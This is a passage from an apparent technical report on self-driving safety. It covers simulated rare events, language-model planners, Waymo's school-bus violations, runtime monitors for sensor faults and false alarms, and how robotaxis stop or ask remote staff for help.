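Engineers can replay a recorded event in simulation with different actions by the car to find out, for example, whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can edit the scene's layout to add road users, alter the road or change the traffic lights. They can use a written description to change the weather or the time of day, or to create an entirely new scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam video into simulated data from Waymo's sensors.

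The published examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex, a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it, and a snow-covered Golden Gate Bridge.

Older simulators often rebuild a street from recorded images. They fail when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because they have no images of areas the real car's sensors could not reach. Waymo's model fills these gaps with plausible detail. Inventing detail is dangerous when a car repairs a dazzled camera image, but in a simulation, matching a real street matters much less as long as the invented part behaves realistically.

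### Simulating a flash, a laser or a smear

Waymo's announcement shows no scenes with a nearby lightning flash, a laser or a dirty lens, and gives no measurements of how closely the generated data matches real sensor data. There are good reasons to doubt that a model trained mainly on videos would get these three events right without extra work.

Genie 3 was trained on videos taken with many different cameras. If a flash saturated part of the picture, the video doesn't show how bright that part of the scene was or what a shorter exposure would have recorded. A generated flash might look convincing to a person but lack the bright band or badly merged exposures that one of Waymo's cameras would produce.

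Much of the damage a laser does to a camera image depends on reflections inside the particular lens, which Peng and colleagues' simulation apparently left out. Lidar data is even harder to simulate. Waymo can learn how spray affects its lidar from its own recordings, but it probably has few, if any, recordings of another laser shining into the lidar, and ordinary videos don't contain lidar data.

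A smear on the camera is the easiest of the three to imitate because it stays in the same part of the picture. Engineers can add it on top of whatever the model generates, but the blur has to match the camera's lens.

Developers also need a world model less for these events than for most others, because these are much easier to stage than, for example, an elephant on a highway. They can shine a laser at a spare camera, set off a bright flash in a dark garage, or put artificial bird droppings on a lens, as Ford did, and record how the sensor responds. They can then apply the recorded effects to thousands of generated streets. To check the result, they could run the perception software on real and simulated versions of the same disturbance and compare which objects it misses.

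In most cases, somebody still has to think of an event before the model can generate it. Dashcam videos partly avoid this problem because they can capture events nobody thought of, and there are far more dashcams than robotaxis. Software can also vary events that developers already know about. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a simulator under development that would recreate situations in which a driving system struggled and then change the details. For instance, a pedestrian might step out half a second earlier, or a parked truck might hide another road user. These variations would reveal more ways for a familiar situation to go wrong, but they are unlikely to produce a completely different event, such as a tornado.

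### Models with general knowledge

Since no collection of events can be complete, some developers want software that can work out a response from general knowledge. They usually start with a vision-language model, which learns from huge amounts of text and images and can answer questions about a picture. A vision-language-action model also produces a path for the car to follow.

*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a major bottleneck in self-driving is shifting from perception to reasoning. In its example, a ball rolls into the street, and a car whose software can infer that a child may follow slows down sooner than a car that brakes only once it detects the child. The survey proposes using a language model to coordinate perception, prediction and planning without replacing them.

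The survey gives only limited support for the idea that developers should now put reasoning ahead of collecting more data. It mainly compares reasoning with perception, and some of its evidence is old, including a 2020 analysis of problems that Waymo and Cruise had reported. More recent failures have involved both reasoning and perception. Waymo's cars have driven into floodwater they had detected, which better reasoning might have prevented. The Teslas in NHTSA's visibility investigation lost track of other vehicles in poor visibility, or never detected them, and reasoning is of little use without that information.

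### What the explanations added

The nuReasoning experiments allow a more direct comparison between reasoning and data. Huang and colleagues asked several models to plan the next five seconds of driving from the decisive moment in each test clip. They scored each path with this formula, in which every part runs from 0 to 1, and multiplied the result by 100:

score = collision avoidance × staying on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded drive)

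Because the first two parts multiply everything else, a smooth and efficient path still scores badly if it hits something.

UniAD and DiffusionDrive are end-to-end networks that do not use language. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 are vision-language-action models, and so is nuVLA, which the researchers built. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from the chipmaker Nvidia, has 10 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts in training. The language model inside nuVLA has 2 billion.

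| Model | What it learned from the nuReasoning clips | Score | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nothing | 50.5 | 2.93 m |
| UniAD | Paths and a bird's-eye view of the scene | 55.7 | 2.05 m |
| DiffusionDrive | Paths | 57.9 | 1.93 m |
| AutoVLA | Paths and explanations of decisions | 59.1 | 2.06 m |
| nuVLA | Paths | 65.0 | 1.94 m |
| nuVLA | Paths and all three kinds of explanation | 73.1 | 1.56 m |

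Alpamayo 1.5 came last, but it was the only model with no training on these clips, so its rank is weak evidence of how good it could be. The two versions of nuVLA make a fairer comparison because they used the same network and clips. Adding explanations raised the score by 8.1 points.

The choice of clips mattered at least as much. When the researchers trained nuVLA on NAVSIM, a collection that does not focus on rare events, it scored 52.6 on the same test. Training on the paths in the nuReasoning clips instead added 12.4 points, even without explanations. Some of that gain may come from differences between the two collections' sensors. In another experiment, the researchers limited roadworks to a fifth of the training clips, and the full model lost 5 points. This also reduced the total amount of data, so they could not tell which change caused the drop. These results suggest that reasoning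 and relevant data are both worth having.

nuVLA did not score higher when it wrote out its reasoning while driving. A version that wrote explanations before planning took 1.71 seconds per decision and scored 70.2. A similar version that was trained on the same kind of explanations but wrote none took 0.20 seconds and scored 70.9. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 23 metres during the longer delay and less than 3 metres during the shorter one. Learning to explain decisions may have taught the network which details of a scene matter, so that writing them out was no longer necessary.

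General knowledge also did not make up for a lack of training on driving. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73% of the multiple-choice questions about motion correctly, but only 38% of those about the consequences of other actions. It gave the right position for an object less than 3% of the time. Training on the clips raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, from 47% to 83% on the questions about other actions. Even then, only 0.2% of its predictions of an object's path over the next five seconds were within a metre of its actual path on average.

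In the planning test, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does, so the test can't show whether the car would recover from a mistake. A safe response that differs from the recorded drive also loses points.

### Advice from a model in the cloud

*HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. A large vision-language model in the cloud describes the hazards around the car and recommends a response. A smaller network combines this advice with the camera images and the car's recent motion to plan a path. The design limits the influence of the advice because the large model may be wrong.

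The researchers tested HERMES on a Waymo collection of about 12 hours of rare and difficult situations. The main score is based on human preferences, and higher is better. HERMES scored 7.39, ahead of Dream-VLA at 7.17, AutoVLA at 6.94, LightEMMA at 6.52 and OpenEMMA at 6.32. It scored highest in ten of the eleven categories, and Dream-VLA led on cyclists. LightEMMA and OpenEMMA are open systems related to EMMA, which Waymo built on Google's Gemini, but their results do not show how EMMA itself would perform.

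On a separate set of clips, HERMES scored 6.81 with the advice and 6.21 without it. Removing the car's recent motion lowered the score more, to 5.51. People had checked the advice for these clips, which nobody could do for a car in traffic. HERMES still came first in the main test, where the advice was unchecked, but the researchers did not measure how much that advice contributed.

They also prepared the advice in advance and did not report the cloud model's size or response time. A car that depended on the cloud would also need a working connection. An earthquake that knocked out phone networks could cut off a whole fleet from the advice just when every car needed it.

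### Letting a model choose but not steer

A long delay can make a model's plan useless. When Pal ran a compressed version of Alpamayo 1.5 on a consumer graphics card, each response took between 8.4 and 24 seconds, and typically about 11. Alpamayo plans only 6.4 seconds ahead, so a car would pass the end of the planned path before receiving it. At 30 miles an hour, the car would travel nearly 150 metres in 11 seconds. Better hardware would shorten the delay, especially since the card was also running the driving simulator.

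Besides the problem of speed, a model of this kind can confidently propose a path that is unsafe or physically impossible, and it has been trained on few rare events. Pal's system, Patronus, therefore uses Alpamayo to reason about the scene and a separate planner, which follows fixed rules, to drive.

The planner runs 20 times a second. Each time, it draws up as many as six options: continue, move slightly to the left or right, change lanes to the left or right, or stop. It then rejects any path that would take the car too close to an obstacle. The gap it requires on each side grows with speed:

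gap = 0.4 metres + 0.05 seconds × speed

At the system's cruising speed of 8.3 metres per second, this comes to about 0.8 metres. Alpamayo chooses among the remaining options while the planner keeps driving based on the most recent answer.

If Alpamayo outputs something else, the planner checks for physical evidence to support it. For example, it allows an emergency acceleration only if another vehicle is less than 30 metres behind and closing at more than 5 metres per second. The planner brakes fully when a collision is imminent, regardless of Alpamayo's output.

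Pal examined 33 minutes of simulated driving and found that much of the design worked as intended, including the emergency braking, but the connection between the two parts was weak. The check on unusual requests never took effect because other software had already converted the requests into ordinary options. The car followed the default option 91% of the time. It also spent 23% of the time stuck, waiting for Alpamayo to suggest a way out. This happened in eight situations, and Alpamayo produced a plan the car could carry out in only three. Pal has not yet compared the system with the planner alone, so there is no evidence that adding Alpamayo improved the driving.

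The simulation also gave the planner the exact position of every nearby object, whereas a real planner would have to rely on the sensors.

A separate planner is still a sensible precaution while models remain slow and unpredictable. Reasoning in words works best in situations that are puzzling but develop slowly. If a bird lands on the front camera while the car is waiting at a light, a model has time to recognise feathers and recommend staying put, but a lightning flash ends before the model can finish reasoning about it.

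### The school buses of Austin

All these methods work only if better training leads to better driving. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a useful test of this, because meeting a stopped school bus is common and easy to foresee. Every American state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus stopped on a two-lane road without a median, according to Education Week (2026).

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. In Austin, Texas, cameras on the school district's buses were recording similar violations.

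Waymo found a software problem that contributed to its cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. It updated the software on 17 November and said it believed the cars now did better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In December it issued a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles to cover the update.

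That month, Waymo also collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to their signals, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The company told The Independent that the joint exercise covered "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo collected this training data for one specific problem, using real buses from the city where the failures were happening.

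The failures continued. On 19 December, a Waymo drove past a bus as a child was preparing to cross the street to board it, though the new data may have been too recent to have an effect. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March, about three months after the data collection. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning", whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket.

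In at least one case, a person made the final mistake. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped for a bus and sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators. Training the car to recognize such buses better might have made the question unnecessary, but it could not have corrected the worker's answer.

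Waymo's description of the software problem suggests another reason the new data may not have been enough. Recordings of flashing lights can teach software to recognise an active school bus, but a car that stops and then drives on also has to learn how long to wait, which is partly a planning problem. Koopman suspects that end-to-end training makes such unwanted behaviour hard to remove. The public evidence doesn't establish which explanation is right, and several may apply.

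Waymo gives a more favourable account, telling The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" and aimed to do better than human drivers around school buses. That is not a high standard, since human drivers illegally pass school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to Education Week, and five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo on 12 January. Waymo also says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

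The Austin figures give this account some support. The district's police had issued 25 tickets by early March, only one more than the number of violations counted by mid-January, although the two counts may not be exactly comparable. The retraining may eventually have worked, or some other change may have helped. Summer holidays also took most school buses off the road for part of the period, and a car gets a ticket only if someone records the violation and acts on it.

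On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had fixed the problem. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The most useful figure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally, before and after each software change. The same figure for human drivers would show whether Waymo's comparison with them is fair. Waymo can at least check a school-bus fix against real buses every school day, whereas it can't routinely check training on generated tornadoes against real ones.

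## Noticing that something is wrong

However much a developer trains its software, a self-driving car will eventually meet something that nobody prepared it for. It can still slow down, stop or ask a person for help, but first it has to detect that its picture of the road may be wrong. Software that checks for such errors while the car is driving is called a runtime monitor.

### Smoke in Las Vegas

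On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at the scene of a fire in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. According to Zoox's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the smoke hid the scene and nobody had yet put out traffic cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with guidance from a remote worker, and emergency crews then blocked two of the three lanes with cones. Nobody reported an injury.

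Zoox wrote that in certain situations its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", but did not explain why. The late, hard braking suggests that the car detected an obstacle but had not recognised that the smoke was limiting its view.

The recall covered all 105 purpose-built robotaxis that Zoox runs on public roads. The company searched its records, found no similar event, and released a software update 25 days after the incident. The update improves the detection of heavy smoke and emergency scenes. It might not help in a dust storm if the engineers designed the software to recognise smoke rather than to measure how far its sensors can still detect objects. Zoox doesn't say which in the filing.

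### Confident and wrong

A network that labels objects usually attaches a confidence score to each label, so a low score might seem to be a ready-made alarm. The problem lies in how most networks calculate the score. They first give every label they know a raw number, and then use the formula

confidence in a label = e^(its raw number) ÷ the sum of e^(raw number) for all labels

Suppose a network has only the labels "road", "car" and "pedestrian", and a patch of smoke produces the raw numbers 6, 1 and 1. Raising e to each number gives about 403, 2.7 and 2.7, so the network's confidence that the smoke is road is 403 ÷ (403 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 99%. The formula compares only these three labels, with no option for "none of these".

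A detector may give no confidence score to an object it misses. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested whether a lidar detector's highest confidence score in each frame could reveal that it had missed something. The result was 43.6 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The method probably did worse than chance because frames with missed objects tended to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains at least one object that is easy to detect.

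*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the term "silent failure" for a confident but wrong output that produces no crash or error code. Predictions can fail this way too. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a car in Las Vegas, and the company updated 270 vehicles to correct an "inaccurately confident prediction", according to The Verge Today's *Amazon’s Zoox issued a robotaxi software recall after a crash*. Shepardson (2025) reports for Reuters that the problem arose above 40 miles an hour, when another vehicle edged out of a roadside driveway.

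A monitor therefore needs something other than the network's own confidence to check against. The table compares four kinds of monitor. The entries for lightning, lasers and birds are inferences from how each monitor works, because no study seems to have tested all four on these events.

| Monitor | What it computes | Lightning flash | Laser on one camera | Bird or dropping on one camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
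| Sensor self-test | Whether one sensor's data has obvious faults | Likely to catch it | Likely to catch it | Likely, unless the dirt is a thin film |
| Sensor comparison | Whether different sensors measure the same distances | Likely if one of them is a lidar | Likely if the dazzle is large | Likely if it covers much of the view |
| Prediction check | Whether objects move and persist as expected | Only if it hides someone already detected | Only if it hides someone already detected | Only if it hides someone already detected |
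| Unfamiliarity score | How far the data lies from the training data | Likely if it fills much of the frame | May miss a small spot | May miss a small dropping |

### Testing each sensor

A camera's self-test can check that frames arrive on time, count saturated pixels and measure sharpness. It can also look for areas of the image that never change, as software that detects dirt on a lens does. These calculations are fast and do not require identifying what is in the scene.

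Smoke and fog are harder to detect this way because the camera is working normally. Few pixels are saturated and none are missing. The picture has low contrast, as it would if the car were facing a grey wall.

Tesla's cars have had a monitor for poor camera visibility since the company began removing radar in 2021. NHTSA's investigation into crashes in glare, fog and dust focuses on this monitor. In its letter of July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla which conditions the monitor cannot detect, how long it takes to detect a condition after it comes into view, and how long the driver then waits for an alert. Even a correct alert can come too late, because a car at 65 miles an hour travels 87 metres in three seconds.

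### Comparing sensors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, look for disturbed sensors by measuring the same distances twice. Two cameras set slightly apart record the same point at slightly different positions in their images. The shift between these positions, in pixels, is

shift = focal length × distance between the cameras ÷ distance to the point

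Software finds the shift by matching the two images. It also uses the lidar's distance measurement to calculate what the shift should be. If the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and more than 5%, the pixel counts as inconsistent. The monitor raises an alarm when too many of the pixels with a lidar measurement are inconsistent.

The researchers added artificial laser spots and false lidar objects to 1,000 sets of data from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. They set the alarm threshold just above the highest value in the undisturbed data, and the monitor still caught 99.5% of the disturbances. Comparing lists of detected objects instead of pixels caught only about 65%, because many disturbances did not hide an important object.

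However, the size of the laser spots made the task easier. Even the smallest was 374 pixels across, in images 375 pixels high. A real laser that dazzled a smaller area would produce fewer inconsistent pixels.

With a lidar and three cameras, the software could also identify the disturbed sensor about 98% of the time, because every comparison involving that sensor failed while the other sensors agreed with one another. This works only if no more than one of the four sensors is disturbed. A lightning flash that saturates all three cameras would still trigger the alarm, but the software could not reliably tell that the lidar was the sensor to trust.

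*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) uses one monitor to compare the outputs of different perception models and another to detect unfamiliar scenes. Both monitors worked in a first trial, but the trial produced no error rates and did not test the automatic switch to a backup system.

### Comparing predictions with what happens

If the software detects a pedestrian 15 metres ahead but does not detect them in the next few frames, something has probably gone wrong with perception, because people do not suddenly vanish from the street.

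Yang and Wang turned this idea into a rule for a simulated car. Whenever the software detects a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead, it must keep detecting that person with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor that enforces the rule uses less than 0.1% as much computing time as the detection network.

The researchers ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of them. In one, low sun saturated the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area. A lightning flash could have the same effect for a shorter time.

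In both runs that the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The researchers would add a rule against this, but somebody has to think of each rule. They also counted failures using the same rule that the monitor enforces, so the 94% detection rate is little evidence of how well it catches other kinds of mistake. Like a tracker, the monitor can't help with someone who first appears during a flash.

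### Measuring unfamiliarity

The fourth kind of monitor checks directly for out-of-distribution input by measuring how much the current data differs from the training data. It is the most appealing kind for unforeseen events because nobody has to describe them in advance.

Schmidt and colleagues built a detector for unfamiliar images in 2025. It takes the features that a network extracts from an image and averages each one over the whole picture, which reduces the image to a list of numbers. It then estimates how common similar lists are in the training data. If they are very rare, the image is unfamiliar.

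They trained the network on Cityscapes, the collection of street images taken in good weather, and tested the detector on several kinds of unfamiliar image. The table shows how many ordinary Cityscapes images the detector wrongly flagged when it was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Real fog, rain, snow and night scenes (ACDC) | 0.33% |
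| Audi's driving recordings (A2D2) | 0.59% |
| Indian roads | 0.79% |
| Cityscapes images with artificial rain | 4.5% |
| Cityscapes images with artificial fog | 64% |

The first three collections come from other cameras and other places, so the detector may partly have recognised the change of camera. It did worse on the artificial rain and fog, where only the weather had changed. The fog result also combines light and thick fog, though the false alarm rate was 84% for the lightest, which barely affected the network's accuracy, and 7% for the thickest.

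Averaging the network's own uncertainty over the image, the obvious alternative, wrongly flagged about 90% or more of ordinary images in every test.

The researchers also painted white boxes over the images to roughly imitate laser dazzle. The detector always found boxes covering more than about 12% of the picture, but could not reliably find those covering less than 0.7%, which can still hide a distant pedestrian.

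A detector can handle unfamiliar data correctly and still make mistakes on familiar data, so Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor to predict missed objects directly. It uses summaries of the lidar detector's internal activity over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, another public dataset. In 918 of these frames, the detector had missed or misplaced at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car.

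Using four frames instead of one helped a little, but the results were still poor. The best version had to flag 24% of the good frames to catch half of the bad ones, and 76% to catch 95%. At the 95% setting, about 18% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 15% if it flagged frames at random. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) suggests this is partly because a detector's internal signals can look normal when it fails. The study compares those signals with the output of a separate, general-purpose model.

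### One true alarm in a hundred

An alarm's reliability depends heavily on how often real problems occur. In a laboratory test, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a laser to blind the depth camera, which measures distances, on a small self-driving test vehicle. The best of seven classifiers flagged 89% of the samples recorded while the camera was blinded, and 80% of its alarms were correct.

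However, about half of the 88,976 samples came from a blinded camera. The two percentages imply that the classifier also flagged about 22% of the normal samples. In a second test, with a tuned threshold, it flagged all 13,902 blinded samples and only 155 of the 3,893 normal ones, or 4%. Because the classifier had learned from examples of the same laser attack, the experiment shows that software can recognise a kind of blinding it has been trained on, which is easier than detecting something unforeseen.

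On the road, real problems are far rarer than half the samples. Suppose a car meets one true anomaly every 10,000 miles, and its monitor catches 99% of them but also raises a false alarm every 100 miles. Over a million miles, there are 100 anomalies and 10,000 false alarms, so

share of alarms that are true = 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

Catching every anomaly would leave the share of alarms that are true at about 1%. Cutting false alarms to one per 10,000 miles would raise it to 50%. Reducing false alarms therefore matters much more than catching the last 1% of anomalies. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, the original monitor would produce 40,000 false alarms and about 400 true ones a week.

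Even a limit of one false alarm per 100 miles is hard to meet. A camera that takes 10 frames a second records 1,200 frames per mile at 30 miles an hour, so the monitor could wrongly flag only one frame in 120,000. The lowest rate in the table of unfamiliar images, 0.33%, would mean about four false alarms every mile.

As with dirt on a lens, engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames in a row. Requiring three would cut the rate to about one false alarm per 23,000 miles if errors in successive frames were independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because an odd-looking building stays in view for many frames and can cause an error in each. The monitor would also then miss a lightning flash that spoils only two frames.

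A second monitor of a different kind can also help. Suppose it confirms 90% of the first monitor's true alarms and only 1% of its false ones. Over the same million miles, 89 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are true, but the car now misses 11 anomalies instead of one.

Small studies can't show whether a monitor is good enough. Yang and Wang recorded no false alarms in their 100 ordinary runs, but they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. If each run were equivalent to a mile of driving, that rate would mean a false alarm about every 28 miles.

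### Slowing down whenever the software is uncertain

One proposal is to accept the false alarms and have the car slow down at every alarm. Slowing down is usually a mild response, and it helps with many hazards whatever their cause. A car on dry asphalt needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour but less than 6 metres from 20, according to the braking formula used for wet roads.

The harm depends on how suddenly the car slows. According to Zoox, one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it in Las Vegas in April 2024, and a motorcycle accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later, a motorcycle riding between lanes in San Francisco ran into the back of another Zoox. NHTSA found that Zoox's vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. The company issued a recall because its software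 "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

By contrast, NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard when it closed its investigation into unexpected braking by Teslas. It added, however, that closing the case did not mean it had ruled out a safety defect.

Slowing gently avoids much of the danger. Suppose the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. In that time, the gap between the cars shrinks by about 8 metres if the car in front brakes at 7 metres per second every second, but by less than 2 metres if it slows at 1.5 metres per second every second.

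The reasonable response to an alarm depends partly on how often alarms are false. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, slowing down is worthwhile when it prevents more than 99 times as much harm in a real alarm as it causes in a false one. Easing off for a few seconds on a quiet street could easily meet this condition, but an emergency stop on a busy highway probably would not. The compromise for conflicting sensors, slowing gently at first and braking hard only after confirmation, also suits these alarms.

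Slowing down after an alarm works only if alarms are fairly rare. A car that slowed down for 76% of good frames, as it would with the missed-object monitor, would hardly ever reach normal speed. Slowing down also comes too late for a lightning flash that is already over, though a car could reasonably drive more slowly throughout a thunderstorm.

The proposal does nothing about silent failures, because the software must detect its own uncertainty before it can respond. In Las Vegas, even slowing down after an early alarm would not have been enough. A robotaxi creeping through the smoke would have been less likely to hit a firefighter, but it would still have been in the way. Before the software update was ready, Zoox strengthened its measures to keep its cars away from active fires. This precaution can work even when a car can't recognise smoke, as long as the company knows where the fire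 is.

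## Stopping, asking for help and pausing the fleet

A driverless car that detects a problem it can't solve should stop, and it can ask a person working remotely for help. If the problem affects a whole city, the company can take all its cars off the road. Stopping and asking for help work well for one car with a bird on its camera, but much less well when hundreds of cars need to do so at once.

### What counts as a minimal risk condition

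SAE International (2021), the engineering body behind the 0-to-5 automation scale, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". A Level 4 car must be able to reach this condition without human help. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for assistance. SAE also allows a car to stop in its current lane, depending on what has failed and where the car is.

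The term "minimal risk condition" sounds safer than it is, because stopping can reduce the risk of a crash but still leave much of it. California's older testing rules used the phrase "low-risk operating condition", but California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the state's new rules, replaced it with SAE's term. SAE's definition mentions only crashes. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, refers to "a collision or other loss", which could arguably include a house that burns down because a stopped car is blocking the fire engine.

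Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposed splitting the term in two. The attainable condition is the best stop the driving system can manage in its present state. The expected condition is the best stop the road and the rest of the vehicle allow, ignoring any weakness in the driving system. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no software could get the car to the shoulder, so both conditions are a stop in the lane. If a car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, it may have to stop in the lane because it can't tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. But the vehicle could still have reached the shoulder, so the driving system has failed, even if stopping in the lane was the best it could do.

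Without the proposal, a minimal risk condition could be whatever stop a system can manage, so any system that can stop would meet the requirement. A Level 3 system, which drives itself but may need a human to take over, would count as Level 4 once it could reliably brake to a halt in its lane. Under the Stanford standard, a car with bird droppings over its only forward camera fails if it stops in traffic beside an empty shoulder.

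Reporting rules may have a similar gap. In *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft international rules, SAE International pointed out that companies would have to report failing to reach a minimal risk condition, but not stopping in an unsafe place.

### Places where stopping is dangerous

If a driverless car stops in a freeway lane, a driver approaching at 65 miles an hour who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 105 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 150 on a wet road. Dipped headlights usually don't reach that far, so at night the driver depends on the stopped car's lights to see it in time. Stopping on the shoulder, if there is one, is much safer.

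On a railway crossing, almost any movement is better than stopping. A train can't steer, and a loaded freight train may need more than a mile to stop. A driverless car should therefore enter a crossing only if there is room for it on the far side. If something goes wrong on the tracks, it should drive clear before asking for advice.

In rising water, a stationary car may start to float. This happens when it displaces its own weight of water:

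depth above the underside = mass ÷ (density of water × area of the underside)

A 2,200-kilogram car with a flat, watertight underside of 8 square metres would float once the water rose about 28 centimetres above it. Real cars leak, so they may need deeper water to float, but a strong current can push a car sideways before it floats. A self-driving car should stop before it reaches the water or, if it is already in, back out the way it came.

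A car that stops in front of a fire engine may be in no danger itself, so software that accounts only for the car's own crash risk may leave it there. Programming cars to make way can cause other mistakes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns the cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on too early. Its description of the defect mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from delaying priority vehicles, which suggests that these features contributed to the cars' failure to stay stopped for children.

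A car that loses every camera will travel some distance without them, even if it brakes immediately. A gentle stop from 30 miles an hour, slowing by 3 metres per second every second, takes 30 metres and 4.5 seconds. If the last good frame showed 40 metres of clear road, the car can stop within that space, though a pedestrian could step into it before it does. A car with working lidar might be able to continue to the kerb. After a lightning flash, the cameras should recover within a fraction of a second, so completing the stop would endanger the driver behind for no benefit.

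Planning software must choose a stopping place before the car needs one and update that choice as the car moves. On a street lined with parked cars, the only place to stop may be the driving lane.

### How a car asks for help

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving, in which a person at a distance steers and brakes. In one of its examples of assistance, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A person looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the car to go ahead. In another, the person gives the car a new path around unannounced roadworks. California's draft rules also let a remote assistant order a car to reach a minimal risk condition.

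Waymo says its remote assistants, which it calls "fleet response" agents, answer queries from the driving system, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The agents can see live and recorded camera footage and a three-dimensional map of what the sensors have detected, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Waymo san francisco power outage*. In November 2025, Waymo announced that its programme had passed an audit by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD.

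Koopman objects when chief executives describe this help as optional advice, like phoning a friend. He regards today's robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and thinks they could not operate safely in general use without the human part. Waymo's cars seldom need this help, but when they do, the software may be at its most unreliable. Koopman gives four conditions for remote assistance to work:

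1. The car has to know when to ask. An overconfident network may carry on without asking.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation. This may mean reviewing what happened earlier, such as whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem.
4. The assistant's mistakes have to be rare, because the car usually has no way to catch them.

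The Zoox that drove into smoke in Las Vegas failed the first condition because it asked for help too late. The Michigan worker who told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals failed the fourth. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that some Zoox cars got stuck in a Las Vegas street blocked by police activity, and that getting them out took about 10 minutes even with remote help. That looks like a failure of the third condition. Koopman claims that every driverless car incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. The claim is hard to disprove, because any mistake the car makes on its own counts as a failure to ask for help.

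The third condition also limits which rare events a person can help with. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, and a car at 30 miles an hour covers about 400 metres in 30 seconds. Remote assistance is therefore mainly for cars that have already stopped or are moving very slowly, such as one waiting at a red light with a bird that won't leave its front camera. It is too slow to help during a lightning flash or a two-second laser attack.

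### The San Francisco power failure

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can cross a dark signal by themselves, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. The table is based on the account Waymo (2026) gave to the California Public Utilities Commission.

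| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars to the depot because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars |
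| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

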